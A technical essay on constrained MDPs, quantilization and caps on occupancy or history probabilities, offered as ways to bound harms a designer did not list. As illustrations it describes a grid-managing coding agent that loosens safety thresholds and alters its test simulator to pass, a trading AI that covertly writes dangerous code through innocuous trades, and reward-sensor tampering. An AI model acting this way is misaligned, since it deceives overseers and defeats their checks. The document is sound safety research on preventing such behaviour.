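The weakness in the four-action example would disappear if the designer listed the missing cost. Its seriousness therefore depends largely on whether designers can list every cost that matters. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty of specification.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a more formal argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They ask how much information about the designer's preferences a fixed objective over outcomes must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent to maximise. Their lower bound is 1/p multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome, where p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent can bring a given outcome about. If p is one in a billion, the objective has to identify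 roughly a billion safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still assumes that the values of different groups are unrelated. Real preferences are more regular than this, so the terabyte figures are hard to take literally.

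Marklund and colleagues' theorem is not about CMDPs either, although a CMDP comes close to its setting. The best policy within the budgets also maximises the reward minus the listed costs, each multiplied by a suitable weight. These weights depend on the environment, whereas the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective without knowing the environment.

Their informal argument applies more directly. A designer can correct an objective for any failure after noticing it, but there are too many failures to list in advance. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A serious blackout becomes more likely. Listing outages and failed tests as costs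 with budgets would not help, because the agent could meet both budgets the same way.

Defenders of constraints usually compare them with another alternative, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties are a poor way to express non-negotiable requirements. A budget is a claim about the system that others can check, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. A language model meant to give no unsafe answers might then give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having stated that trade.

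They also show that it can be hard to hit a target with penalties. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights came within one percentage point of the target, although a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusted the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes.

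This problem is harder to fix for the warehouse robot. With a penalty of λ for crossing, its total score is (10 − λ)x, so it crosses at once if λ is below 10 and never crosses if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same. No penalty makes the policy that uses half of the possible crossing cost the only optimal one, but a budget of 0.05 does.

Wendl and colleagues go further and say that separating safety from the objective prevents agents from exploiting the reward function through harmful behaviour. This is true of harms that the cost function measures, because no amount of reward increases the agent's budget, but it is too strong for other harms. In the four-action example, reward and listed cost are fully separate and the agent meets its budget exactly, yet it takes the most harmful action 80% of the time because that action has the highest utility.

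Budgets are therefore a good way to enforce a requirement that the designer can already state and measure. The defenders' arguments do not resolve the objection about unlisted harms, because a fixed penalty also omits them. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities (for example, by keeping it close to a base policy) or letting it keep learning what people want while it acts.

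## A constrained MDP with one budget for each state and action

A CMDP can match the quantilizer's protection against every additive cost. The designer gives each state-action pair a budget of 1/q times the base policy's occupancy of that pair, instead of naming harms.

To see why this works, suppose the designer requires that

J(π, c) ≤ (1/q) · J(π_base, c) for every non-negative cost function c(s, a).

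Both sides are weighted sums of occupancies, so the proofs for a single decision carry over in both directions, with pairs in place of actions. The requirement is therefore equivalent to one cap for each pair:

μ(s, a) ≤ μ_base(s, a)/q.

Each cap is an ordinary CMDP budget. Its listed cost is 1 whenever the agent is at that pair and 0 otherwise, so the expected total of the cost is the pair's occupancy. The whole problem is a linear program:

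maximise Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

- the flow equations, one for each state;
- 0 ≤ μ(s, a) ≤ μ_base(s, a)/q for each state and action.

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 10,000 unknowns, 1,000 flow equations and 10,000 caps. This is a moderate size for linear programming software, especially because each cap involves only one unknown. The program always has a solution because the base policy meets every cap, whereas a CMDP with hand-set budgets may have none.

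Suppose the warehouse robot's base policy crosses with probability 1/91 at each step. Its occupancies are then 0.90 for waiting, 0.01 for crossing and 0.09 for being on the right. With q = 0.2, the caps are 4.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The best policy has a crossing occupancy of 0.05, the same as under the earlier hand-set budget, but the caps also limit expected floor wear, wherever it occurs, to five times what the base policy causes.

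*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the set of possible occupancy measures as a compact convex polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. The caps remove the part of this solid that departs too far from the base policy. The paper proves that when there is a single budget and every unrestricted optimum exceeds it, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. By the same reasoning, when there are many caps and every unrestricted optimum breaks at least one, the best permitted policy reaches at least one cap. If it were below all of them, the agent could mix in a little of a better, forbidden policy and get more reward without breaking any cap.

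### What the designer must know

The program requires the base policy's occupancies and the transition probabilities. A designer can estimate the occupancies by watching people work, without understanding how the environment responds to their actions. Predicting the occupancies of an untried policy is harder and requires the transition probabilities. As in any CMDP, errors in these probabilities can lead the agent to exceed its budgets.

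If the estimated base occupancy of one state-action pair is three times too high, the guarantee for harm at that pair is three times weaker. If people visit a pair so rarely that it doesn't appear in the records, its cap is zero and the agent has to avoid it, even if it is harmless.

The designer can also add ordinary budgets for the listed costs to the same program. In the earlier example with four actions, an agent under both sets of limits takes A with probability 0.20, C with 0.55 and D with 0.25. Its listed cost is 0.8, the same as the CMDP agent's, and its unlisted cost is 5, the same as the quantilizer's. Its utility is 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the CMDP agent and 5.5 for the quantilizer. But adding budgets can leave the program without a solution, because the caps also limit how often the agent can take the harmless alternatives.

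### Capping each choice or capping occupancy

A simpler approach would cap each choice separately, so that in every state the agent takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. This gives much weaker protection, because the ratios multiply over successive steps.

Suppose an agent first goes left or right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 1. After going right, the agent chooses between r1, with a reward of 2, and r2, with a reward of 10. The base policy goes right with probability 0.1 and then picks r2 with probability 0.1. Each state can occur at only one step, so discounting would scale the base policy's occupancies and the agent's equally. We can therefore use plain probabilities. The table shows the best policy under each kind of cap with q = 0.2.

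| | Left | Right, then r1 | Right, then r2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Factor of 5 on each choice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Factor of 5 on occupancy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.90 |

With a cap on each choice, the agent can go right half the time and then pick r2 in half of those cases. It therefore reaches r2 a quarter of the time, 25 times as often as the base policy. If r2 has an unlisted cost of 100, the expected cost is 1 for the base policy, 25 for this agent and 5 for the agent with capped occupancy.

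The designer could tighten the cap on each choice to √5, or about 2.24, so that the two ratios multiply to 5. The agent would then reach r2 with probability 0.05, as under the occupancy cap, but its reward would be only 1.62. The occupancy program does better by using the whole factor of 5 on the first choice. After going right, the agent then picks r2 one time in ten, as the base policy does.

A cap on each choice can also be stricter than necessary. The warehouse robot's best policy crosses with probability 1/11 at each step on the left, over eight times the base policy's 1/91. But its crossing occupancy is only five times as high, because it spends less time on the left.

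Capping each choice lets the agent check the cap in its current state without knowing the transition probabilities. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) prove that if no action is more than α times as likely as under a safe base policy, the chance of breaking a safety rule during an episode of T steps is at most α^T times the base policy's chance. They estimate the base chance from trial runs. For example, 1,000 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that it is at most 0.3%. With α = 1.1 and ten steps, the new policy's chance is then at most about 0.8%. With a hundred steps, the multiplier is nearly 14,000 and the bound is useless. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the bound for tasks with short episodes.

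Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related negative result about penalties. Their agent maximises a stated reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The stated reward correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. The penalty can be any increasing function of the average f-divergence between the agent's and the base policy's action probabilities. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, averages a convex function of the probability ratios. For any such penalty and any imperfect correlation, however strong, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

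In their counterexample, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one and never return, and the stated reward is wrongly higher in the bad state. The base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the harmful policy leaves with probability 2(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, so they differ by only one percentage point. But the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds. As γ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities vanishes but the shift in occupancy remains, so a penalty on occupancies would still penalize the harmful policy.

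The theorem does not directly concern the ratio cap. The harmful policy spends about 4/3 as long in the bad state as the base policy does, so an occupancy cap with q = 0.2 would permit it. The cap's guarantee would still hold, since it limits harm to five times the base level and does not require an improvement on the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities in each state, but over time it moves patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

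If the agent makes only one decision in each situation, the divergence between action probabilities equals the divergence between occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this also holds for KL divergence over many steps, when the discounted action divergences are added up, if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. A language model that writes one token at a time meets these conditions, because its state is the text so far. The equality applies to the accumulated divergence, so limiting each step separately does not limit the total to the same amount. In the two-step example, which also meets the conditions, a limit of a factor of 5 on each choice allowed a factor of 25 overall.

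### Kosoy's quantilal policy

In 2018, Kosoy formulated quantilization in an MDP as a game with an unknown penalty. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses a non-negative penalty P(s) for each state. The adversary may choose any penalties whose expected discounted average under the base policy is at most 1. The agent's score is its expected reward minus η times its expected penalty, where the designer sets η > 0. The *quantilal policy* is the one with the highest guaranteed score.

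The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state where the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the base policy's is largest. A penalty of 1/μ_base(s) on that state uses up the adversary's allowance. The agent's expected penalty is then μ(s)/μ_base(s), so its guaranteed score is

E[R] − η · max μ(s)/μ_base(s), with the maximum over all states s.

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) writes this as E[R] − η · exp D∞, where D∞ is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. Taylor measures the same divergence in bits of unnaturalness, using a base-2 logarithm. If the agent visits a state that the base policy never visits, the adversary can make the penalty there arbitrarily large, so the guaranteed score has no lower limit.

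Kosoy's penalties depend only on the state. To cover harms that depend on the action, the designer can record the latest action in the state.

The parameter η penalizes the ratio instead of capping it. In the two-step example, let k be the largest ratio. The best expected reward is 1 + 0.18k for k up to 10, and 2 + 0.08k for k from 10 to 100. At k = 100, the agent always picks r2. An agent that is penalized η for each unit of k copies the base policy if η is above 0.18, chooses k = 10 if η is between 0.08 and 0.18, and always picks r2 if η is below 0.08. Every quantilal policy is also the best policy under a cap equal to its own ratio. But a penalty is less precise than a cap, because no value of η makes k = 5 the only best choice.

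Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the stated reward overestimates the true reward under the base policy. The guaranteed score is then a lower bound on the agent's true expected reward. Suppose r2's stated reward of 10 is an error and its true reward is 0. The base policy picks r2 once in a hundred tries, so η is 0.1. The quantilal policy always goes right and then picks r2 one time in ten. Its stated reward is 2.8, and its guaranteed score is 2.8 − 0.1 · 10 = 1.8, which equals its true reward. The base policy's true reward is 1.08, and an agent that always picks r2 gets a true reward of 0.

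#### What the best policy looks like

Kosoy proves that the quantilal policy doesn't need to depend on the past. Given any policy that uses its whole history, we can construct a new one that, at each step and in each state, averages the original policy's choices there over all possible histories. The new policy has the same probability of being in each state at each step, so its rewards and penalties are the same too. It depends only on the current state and the step number, which makes it a *Markov policy*.

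With the standard discounting, averaging over the step numbers as well gives a *stationary policy*, which depends only on the current state. An ordinary MDP also has an optimal stationary policy that chooses one action with certainty in each state, but a quantilal policy generally has to randomise. In the two-step example with q = 0.2, the only policy without randomness that meets the caps always goes left and earns 1, less than the base policy's 1.18.

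The quantilal policy also depends on the probabilities of the starting states, because these affect the base policy's occupancies and therefore which states count as unusual. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy can be optimal from every starting state.

Kosoy first showed how to approximate the quantilal policy to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The later post gives an exact method for problems with rational numbers as inputs. It uses a linear program whose unknowns are the occupancies and the guaranteed score. Besides the flow equations, the program has one inequality for each state that the base policy visits:

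guaranteed score ≤ E[R] − η · μ(s)/μ_base(s).

Each inequality covers the case where the adversary puts the whole penalty on one state. These inequalities are enough because any permitted penalty on these states is at most a weighted average of the single-state penalties. The program also sets the agent's occupancy to zero in states that the base policy never visits.

#### Why the agent no longer samples from the top fraction

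A single-decision quantilizer can give the actions any probabilities that add up to one. In an MDP, the flow equations also restrict the occupancies. Kosoy notes that without this restriction the solution would again sample from a top fraction, this time of the base policy's occupancy.

Suppose instead that going right leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. One room has a reward of 10 and the other has nothing, while going left still earns 1. The base policy goes right one time in ten, so it reaches each room with probability 0.05. Sampling from the top fifth of these outcomes would reach the good room a quarter of the time and go left otherwise, for an average reward of 3.25. No policy can do this, because an agent that goes right reaches the empty room just as often as the good one. The best policy under the caps goes right half the time and earns 3 on average. It reaches the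 empty room, the worst of the three outcomes, with probability 0.25, which is the most the cap allows.

The linear program still has a kind of cutoff for each state s, given as before by the value v(s) that the dual assigns to it. At the optimum, the agent uses a pair up to its cap if the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is above v(s), and never uses it if the sum is below. In at least one optimal solution, the number of pairs used above zero but below their caps is no greater than the number of states. With a single decision, this means one cutoff and at most one action that the agent uses only in part, as in a quantilizer. With many states, the cutoffs depend on one another, so the designer has to solve the whole problem to find them.

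### Problems too large for a linear program

An agent that learns from experience could in principle treat the caps like any other CMDP budgets, but Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) explain in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why standard methods struggle with this. Those methods learn a separate value function to predict the future total of each listed cost. With one cost for each state, they would need an enormous number of value functions, or infinitely many if the states are continuous.

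Qin and colleagues instead constrain the *state density*, which is the state occupancy without the factor 1 − γ. The designer gives each state a lower and an upper limit. In one example, electric vehicles travel around Manhattan, and each charging station has a limit on vehicle density. Setting each upper limit to 1/q times the base policy's density and each lower limit to zero gives the ratio cap on states, although they did not design the method for unknown harms.

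The algorithm is a primal-dual method with a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. In each round, it trains a policy on the reward minus the multipliers for the upper limits, plus the multipliers for the lower limits. It then runs the policy, measures how often the policy visits each state, and adjusts the multipliers.

The agent needs only one value function, because all the Lagrange multipliers adjust the same reward. Qin and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a nearly optimal policy with a bounded error, even if training in each round is imperfect.

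In the two-step example, with r1 and r2 as states and a factor of 5, penalties of 1 for r1 and 9 for r2 work. Subtracting them leaves every option with a reward of 1. The penalties act as the worst-case unlisted cost, which is highest where the reward is highest. Every policy then scores the same, including those that break the caps, as with the warehouse robot's penalty of 10. The algorithm therefore stops only when the measured densities also meet the caps.

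The method does not require the transition probabilities, since it measures densities by running the policy. But the early policies may break the caps, and an unlisted harm could happen during those runs. For dangerous tasks, the designer would need a simulator, and the guarantee would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) keeps ordinary cost functions but allows a continuous range of them, each with its own budget. In one example, a ship must limit its pollution at every point in a region of sea. In another, an underwater drone's energy use depends on unknown salinity, temperature and currents, and must stay within its battery's capacity whatever they are.

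Their algorithm for small problems begins with a single constraint. It solves the linear program, searches the whole range of constraints for the one the solution violates most, adds that constraint and solves again. It stops when the worst violation is below a tolerance. For neural-network policies, a second algorithm takes a training step towards higher reward if the worst violation is small enough, and otherwise takes one that reduces one of the violated costs.

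The set of all additive cost functions between 0 and 1 fits this framework if the budget for each function is 1/q times the base policy's total. The most violated constraint is easy to find, because its cost is 1 at every state-action pair above its cap and 0 elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds for small problems grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe the range. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 4 if there are two parameters, and by 2^10,000 if there is one for each of 10,000 pairs. The finite list of caps is far better for protecting against every additive cost. The continuous version is more useful when the designer knows the general form of the harm and is uncertain about only a few numbers.

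### Quantilizing over states without a base policy

Quantilizing over states can also work without a trusted base policy, if the designer has reason to think that few states are dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. For example, a house robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most n of the S states have a wrong reading.

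In the simplest version, the agent can reach every state and stay there. It explores until it has seen all the states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains in it. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are common, with at most a fraction δ of states having a true reward below δ, for every δ. At least (1 − δ)·S states then have an observed reward of δ or more in the worst case they consider, and at most n of these are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

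δ · (1 − n/((1 − δ)·S)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(n/S), which guarantees an average reward of (1 − √(n/S))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all the reward.

This is the quantilizer's bound with a uniform base distribution over states and the fraction q set to 1 − δ. A state chosen uniformly at random is corrupt with probability n/S, and the quantilizing agent chooses a corrupt state at most 1/(1 − δ) times as often. The protection comes from there being few corrupt states, so it holds even if people never visit the good ones.

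In most tasks, an agent cannot earn a high reward by staying in one place. It could instead sample from the policies with the highest observed rewards, but this can fail badly. If there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, the best-scoring policies may all get their reward from it, and choosing randomly among them gives no protection.

Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to get their rewards from separate sets of states. Their result covers *unichain* problems, where the long-run share of time a stationary policy spends in each state does not depend on the starting state. Each state in a policy's set must contribute at least δ divided by the set's size to the policy's average observed reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets together and follows the policy whose set contains that state. If the sets contain M states in total,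 the agent's average true reward is at least δ·(1 − n/M).

This bound is often weak because an agent that must travel between rewarding states spends little time in each. If each candidate policy has a single rewarding state and spends a tenth of its time there, δ can be at most 0.1, and the guarantee is below 0.1 no matter how few states are corrupt. Finding the sets also requires estimating the value of every stationary policy, so Everitt and colleagues present this general agent as purely theoretical.

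They tested the simpler agent in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.01, while the quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agent earned 0.05 with δ = 0.8 and 0.38 with δ = 0.2. The results varied widely between runs, since an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there.

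## Costs that depend on the whole course of events

Occupancy caps protect against every additive cost, but some harms come from a combination of choices, such as taking a sleeping pill and drinking whisky. Taylor showed how much such combinations matter in the forum post *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*, listed on GreaterWrong.

### Two games and a million trades

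In Taylor's first example, an agent plays two separate games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 0.125.

The agent can quantilize each game separately, drawing each number from the range 0.875 to 1, or it can treat the two numbers as one action and quantilize the pair. In the second case, it draws uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are an eighth of all possible pairs. Suppose harm occurs only if both numbers are at least 0.875.

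| | Expected utility | Chance of harm | Multiple of base chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Quantilizing the pair | 1.667 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Quantilizing each game | 1.875 | 1 | 64 |

Quantilizing each game separately earns more, but it multiplies the chance of harm by 64 instead of 8. An occupancy cap with a factor of 8 would not prevent this, because in each game the agent picks no range of numbers more than 8 times as often as it would under the base distribution.

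Taylor calls the weaker requirement behind such caps the *additive cost constraint*. It applies the 1/q bound only to costs of the form c′(a_1) + c′(a_2), where a_1 and a_2 are the choices in the two games. Separate quantilizing always satisfies it, because the expected cost of each game is at most 1/q times its base level, and so the total is too. The harm in the table is not such a sum, since neither number causes harm alone.

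Taylor's second example shows how large the gap can become. An AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 in a file, then runs the file as a program after a million trades. The AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI.

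Each trade looks ordinary, and the AI makes none of them more than twice as often as the base distribution does. Under the additive constraint, it therefore counts as at most twice as costly as random trading. But this AI writes a given n-bit program with certainty, while random trading would write it with probability only 2^−n.

Taylor did not expect an agent that quantilizes each trade separately to do this, but the additive constraint permits a policy that does. A less contrived example is an agent that tampers with the sensors that measure its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that overriding sensors may require very deliberate sequences of actions, in which case few policies would do it by chance.

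### Capping every full history

A stronger requirement covers these cases. Let a history h be the complete record of a task, with every state and action in order. The agent must make no history more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does:

Pr_π(h) ≤ Pr_base(h)/q for every history h.

The proofs for a single decision also work with histories in place of actions. This cap is therefore equivalent to the 1/q bound for every non-negative cost c(h), including costs that depend on the whole course of events. With q = 0.2, the trading AI would write a given 20-bit program with probability at most 5/2^20, or about five in a million.

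To see what the cap requires of the agent, write out the probability of a history. With h_t as the record up to the state at step t,

Pr_π(h) = ν(s_0) · π(a_0 | h_0) · P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · π(a_1 | h_1) · P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) · …

The base policy's probability has the same starting and transition terms. They cancel when we divide one by the other, so the cap becomes

Π π(a_t | h_t)/π_base(a_t | h_t) ≤ 1/q, multiplying over all steps t.

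The agent can check this condition without knowing how the world responds to its actions, whereas occupancy caps require the transition probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation. It limits the ratio between the probabilities under an optimised policy and those under a safe one, and uses records of the safe policy to find how high the limit can be before a listed loss, such as false claims in medical answers, exceeds a set tolerance. This limit also restrains unlisted harms, but only the listed loss determines how tight it is.

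The transition terms cancel only if the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. If other traders recognise the AI's orders and react to them differently, the terms no longer cancel.

The cap is also sensitive to errors in the model of the base policy, because the errors at each step multiply. If the model overstates the probability of each action in some harmful history by 1%, then after 1,000 steps it overstates the probability of the whole history by a factor of about 21,000. The cap on that history is too loose by the same factor.

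#### A tighter limit from the worst runs

If the designer can measure a cost, the base policy's record gives a tighter limit on it than 1/q times the average. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) consider an adversary that changes a process's transition probabilities to make its total cost as high as possible. The adversary can multiply the probability of any course of events by at most η. They prove that the highest expected cost it can cause is the conditional value-at-risk at level 1/η, which is the average cost over the costliest 1/η of runs under the original probabilities.

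An agent under the whole-history cap changes the base policy's probabilities within the same kind of limit, with η = 1/q. Its expected cost is therefore at most the base policy's average cost over its worst fraction q of runs. Suppose q is 0.2, and the base policy's runs cost 10 on average but 30 on average in the worst fifth. The bound is then 30, which is lower than the 50 given by dividing the overall average by q. The agent's highest achievable expected cost may be lower still, because it controls its own actions but not the world's chance events.

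### A running allowance

The agent can enforce the cap without listing any histories. It keeps a single number B, the allowance, which starts at 1/q. At each step, it does two things:

1. It chooses action probabilities with π(a) ≤ B · π_base(a) for every action a.
2. After taking an action a, it multiplies B by π_base(a)/π(a).

To prove that this works, let R be the product of the ratios so far, starting at 1. Each action multiplies R by π(a)/π_base(a) and B by the inverse, so B always equals 1/(q·R). The rule for choosing probabilities requires the next ratio to be at most 1/(q·R), which keeps the new product at or below 1/q.

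The rule also permits everything the cap allows. Summing the caps over all continuations of a partial history gives the same cap on the partial history, which is what the rule enforces at each step. The allowance never falls below 1, so the agent may always copy the base policy.

The table shows what happens if the trading AI has q = 0.2 and tries to sell every minute.

| Minute | Allowance | Highest chance of selling | Allowance after selling |
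|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If it sells in the first three minutes, it must toss a fair coin from then on. The same holds for any other sequence it tries to write. It can guarantee the first two bits and gets a small advantage on the third, but every later bit is random.

The allowance has to cover the whole period over which a harm can build up. If the AI got a new allowance of 5 each day, it could write two more bits of the program each day.

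#### How the allowance grows back

The allowance increases when the agent takes an action that it makes less likely than the base policy does. For example, if the pair quantilizer in Taylor's two games names one number after the other, it starts with an allowance of 8 and favours high first numbers. It picks numbers close to 1 about four times as often as the base distribution does, and picking one reduces the allowance to 2, so the second number comes from the top half of the range. It picks numbers close to 0.6 only 0.8 times as often, and picking one raises the allowance to 10, so the second number comes from the top tenth.

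The agent cannot build up its allowance on purpose. Before it acts, the expected value of the next allowance is

Σ π(a) · B · π_base(a)/π(a) = B · Σ π_base(a), summed over the actions that the agent might take.

The base probabilities add up to at most 1, so the allowance never rises on average. If the trading AI sells with probability 0.9, its allowance of 5 falls to about 2.8 when it sells and rises to 25 when it buys, so the average is still 5.

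*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) uses the same bookkeeping for risk-averse planning. It describes a game against an adversary in which a variable y tracks the total factor by which the adversary has changed the probability of a history. The allowance B corresponds to 1/y.

If rewards and base probabilities depend only on the current state, the agent doesn't need to remember anything about the past except B. Let V(s, B) be the highest expected future reward from state s with allowance B, without the factor 1 − γ. Then

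V(s, B) = max Σ π(a) · [r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, B · π_base(a)/π(a))],

where the maximum is over all action probabilities that the allowance permits. The designer needs the transition probabilities to find the best policy in this way, although the agent doesn't need them to obey the cap. Since B can take any value from 1 upwards, a computer would have to calculate V for selected values and estimate the rest.

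#### A running budget for language models

This shortcut doesn't help a language model, whose state is the entire text so far. The same problem arises in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to stop a capable model from reproducing copyrighted books. The base policy is a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In one version of the method, no text may be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model, which is the whole-history cap with 1/q = e^K. Finding the best distribution over whole texts would mean searching an exponentially large space, so the method chooses the probabilities for one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

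The method releases the budget K evenly over the length of the text and carries forward any unused part. At each step, it counts the largest ratio that any token could have had against the budget, even if the chosen token's ratio was small. The guarantee still holds, but budget that has been used is never restored. In Taylor's two games, this kind of accounting would allow a factor of √8, or about 2.83, in each game. The agent would draw both numbers from the top 35% and earn 1.646, slightly less than the pair quantilizer's 1.667.

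He and colleagues prefer a version that limits the KL divergence, which is an average. They consider the worst-case version too restrictive for copyright, where disputes depend on substantial similarity and not on one highly probable token. That reasoning is specific to copying. The worst-case limit applies to every text, which is the reason to use the method for harms that nobody has foreseen.

### Why an ordinary budget is weaker

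Taking logarithms makes the whole-history cap resemble a CMDP budget. Each action has a cost of ln(π(a)/π_base(a)), the total may not exceed ln(1/q), and ln B is the remaining budget. But there are two important differences.

A CMDP budget limits only the expected total, as Rigter and colleagues point out, while the running allowance limits the total on every course of events. Suppose the trading AI's expected total may be at most ln 5, or about 1.61. It could write a harmful 20-bit program with probability 1/7 and otherwise trade at random. The program has a log ratio of 11.9 and every other sequence has one of about −0.15, so the expected total is 1.57, which is within the budget. The running allowance would limit the probability of writing that program to about five in a million.

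The cost also depends on the policy. Selling has a cost of ln 2 if the AI had probability 1 of selling, and zero if it had probability 1/2. A standard CMDP assigns a fixed cost to selling in a given state, and no such fixed costs can reproduce the running allowance.

A designer who trains a policy to respect the cap, instead of enforcing it at every step, also can't rely on test runs alone to show that the policy does so. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a coding model, sets a budget for the total divergence over a long session. It notes that staying within the budget at every position of an observed session is only a diagnostic for that session. The guarantee requires the condition to hold on practically every session that could occur. A thousand clean test runs of the trading AI would reveal little about a sequence it writes once in a million runs.

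### How much of the past to record

Occupancy caps and the whole-history cap are the same if the state records the full history. Each partial history can then occur at only one step t, so its occupancy is its probability times (1 − γ)·γ^t. This factor is the same for the agent and the base policy, so it cancels. This is why occupancy caps gave full protection in the earlier two-step example, where the state recorded everything that had happened.

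The drawback is the number of constraints, since a linear program would need a cap for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences of a million trades. The running allowance avoids listing these caps, but it still spreads a single factor of 1/q over all million trades.

If the designer knows which past events matter, as with the pill and the whisky, the state needs to record only enough to determine the cost added at each step. The designer does not have to know how large that cost is. For the trading AI, the possibilities range widely:

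| What the harm can depend on | What to record besides the minute | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| The current trade only | Nothing | 1 |
| Whether one particular event has happened | Yes or no | 2 |
| The last ten trades | The previous nine trades | 512 |
| The total number of sales | The number so far | Up to 1,000,000 |
| The exact sequence | All earlier trades | Up to 2^999,999 |

Tracking a running total is enough to handle some harms that seem to depend on the whole past. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) treats an objective that depends on how far the total reward falls short of a target. All the agent needs to know about its history is how much more reward it needs to reach the target. Similarly, if the state records total losses, occupancy caps can cover any harm that begins when losses pass some level, even if the designer does not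 know the level.

A harm that leaves a visible trace needs no extra record. If the state shows whether the reward sensors are working, a cap on the time spent with broken sensors covers tampering, however the agent does it. Taylor's trading example is difficult because the other computer and its file are outside the model.

### Taylor's open question

Taylor thought that quantilizing many choices independently is usually harmless. She asked for a condition that would allow this, or something like it, but forbid the AI that writes a program with its trades. Such a condition would be weaker than a bound on every cost that depends on the whole course of events, and stronger than the constraint on additive costs.

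A limit on the probabilities of histories cannot distinguish an independent quantilizer from the AI that writes the program. With q = 0.5 and two equally likely options, an independent quantilizer always takes the trade with the higher expected utility. If the utilities are known in advance, it makes one sequence of n trades certain, raising that sequence's probability to 2^n times its base value. The AI that writes the program makes a different sequence certain, raising its probability by the same factor. A condition that permits one agent and forbids the other has to rely on an assumption about which sequences are harmful.

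If harm depends on only a few consecutive trades at a time, occupancy caps on every run of ten trades, at every minute, give the full 1/q bound. With q = 0.5, these caps allow the AI to quantilize one trade in ten indefinitely, whereas a single such trade can use up the entire allowance under the whole-history cap.

These caps also give some protection if the assumption is wrong. To write a longer program, the AI has to get a run of ten bits right, and the caps limit the chance of that to 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. Using runs of thirty trades lowers the limit to about two in a billion but requires over a billion caps for every minute. The state must include the minute, because otherwise the caps would apply only to averages over time, and a program in which all ten-bit patterns were about equally common could pass.

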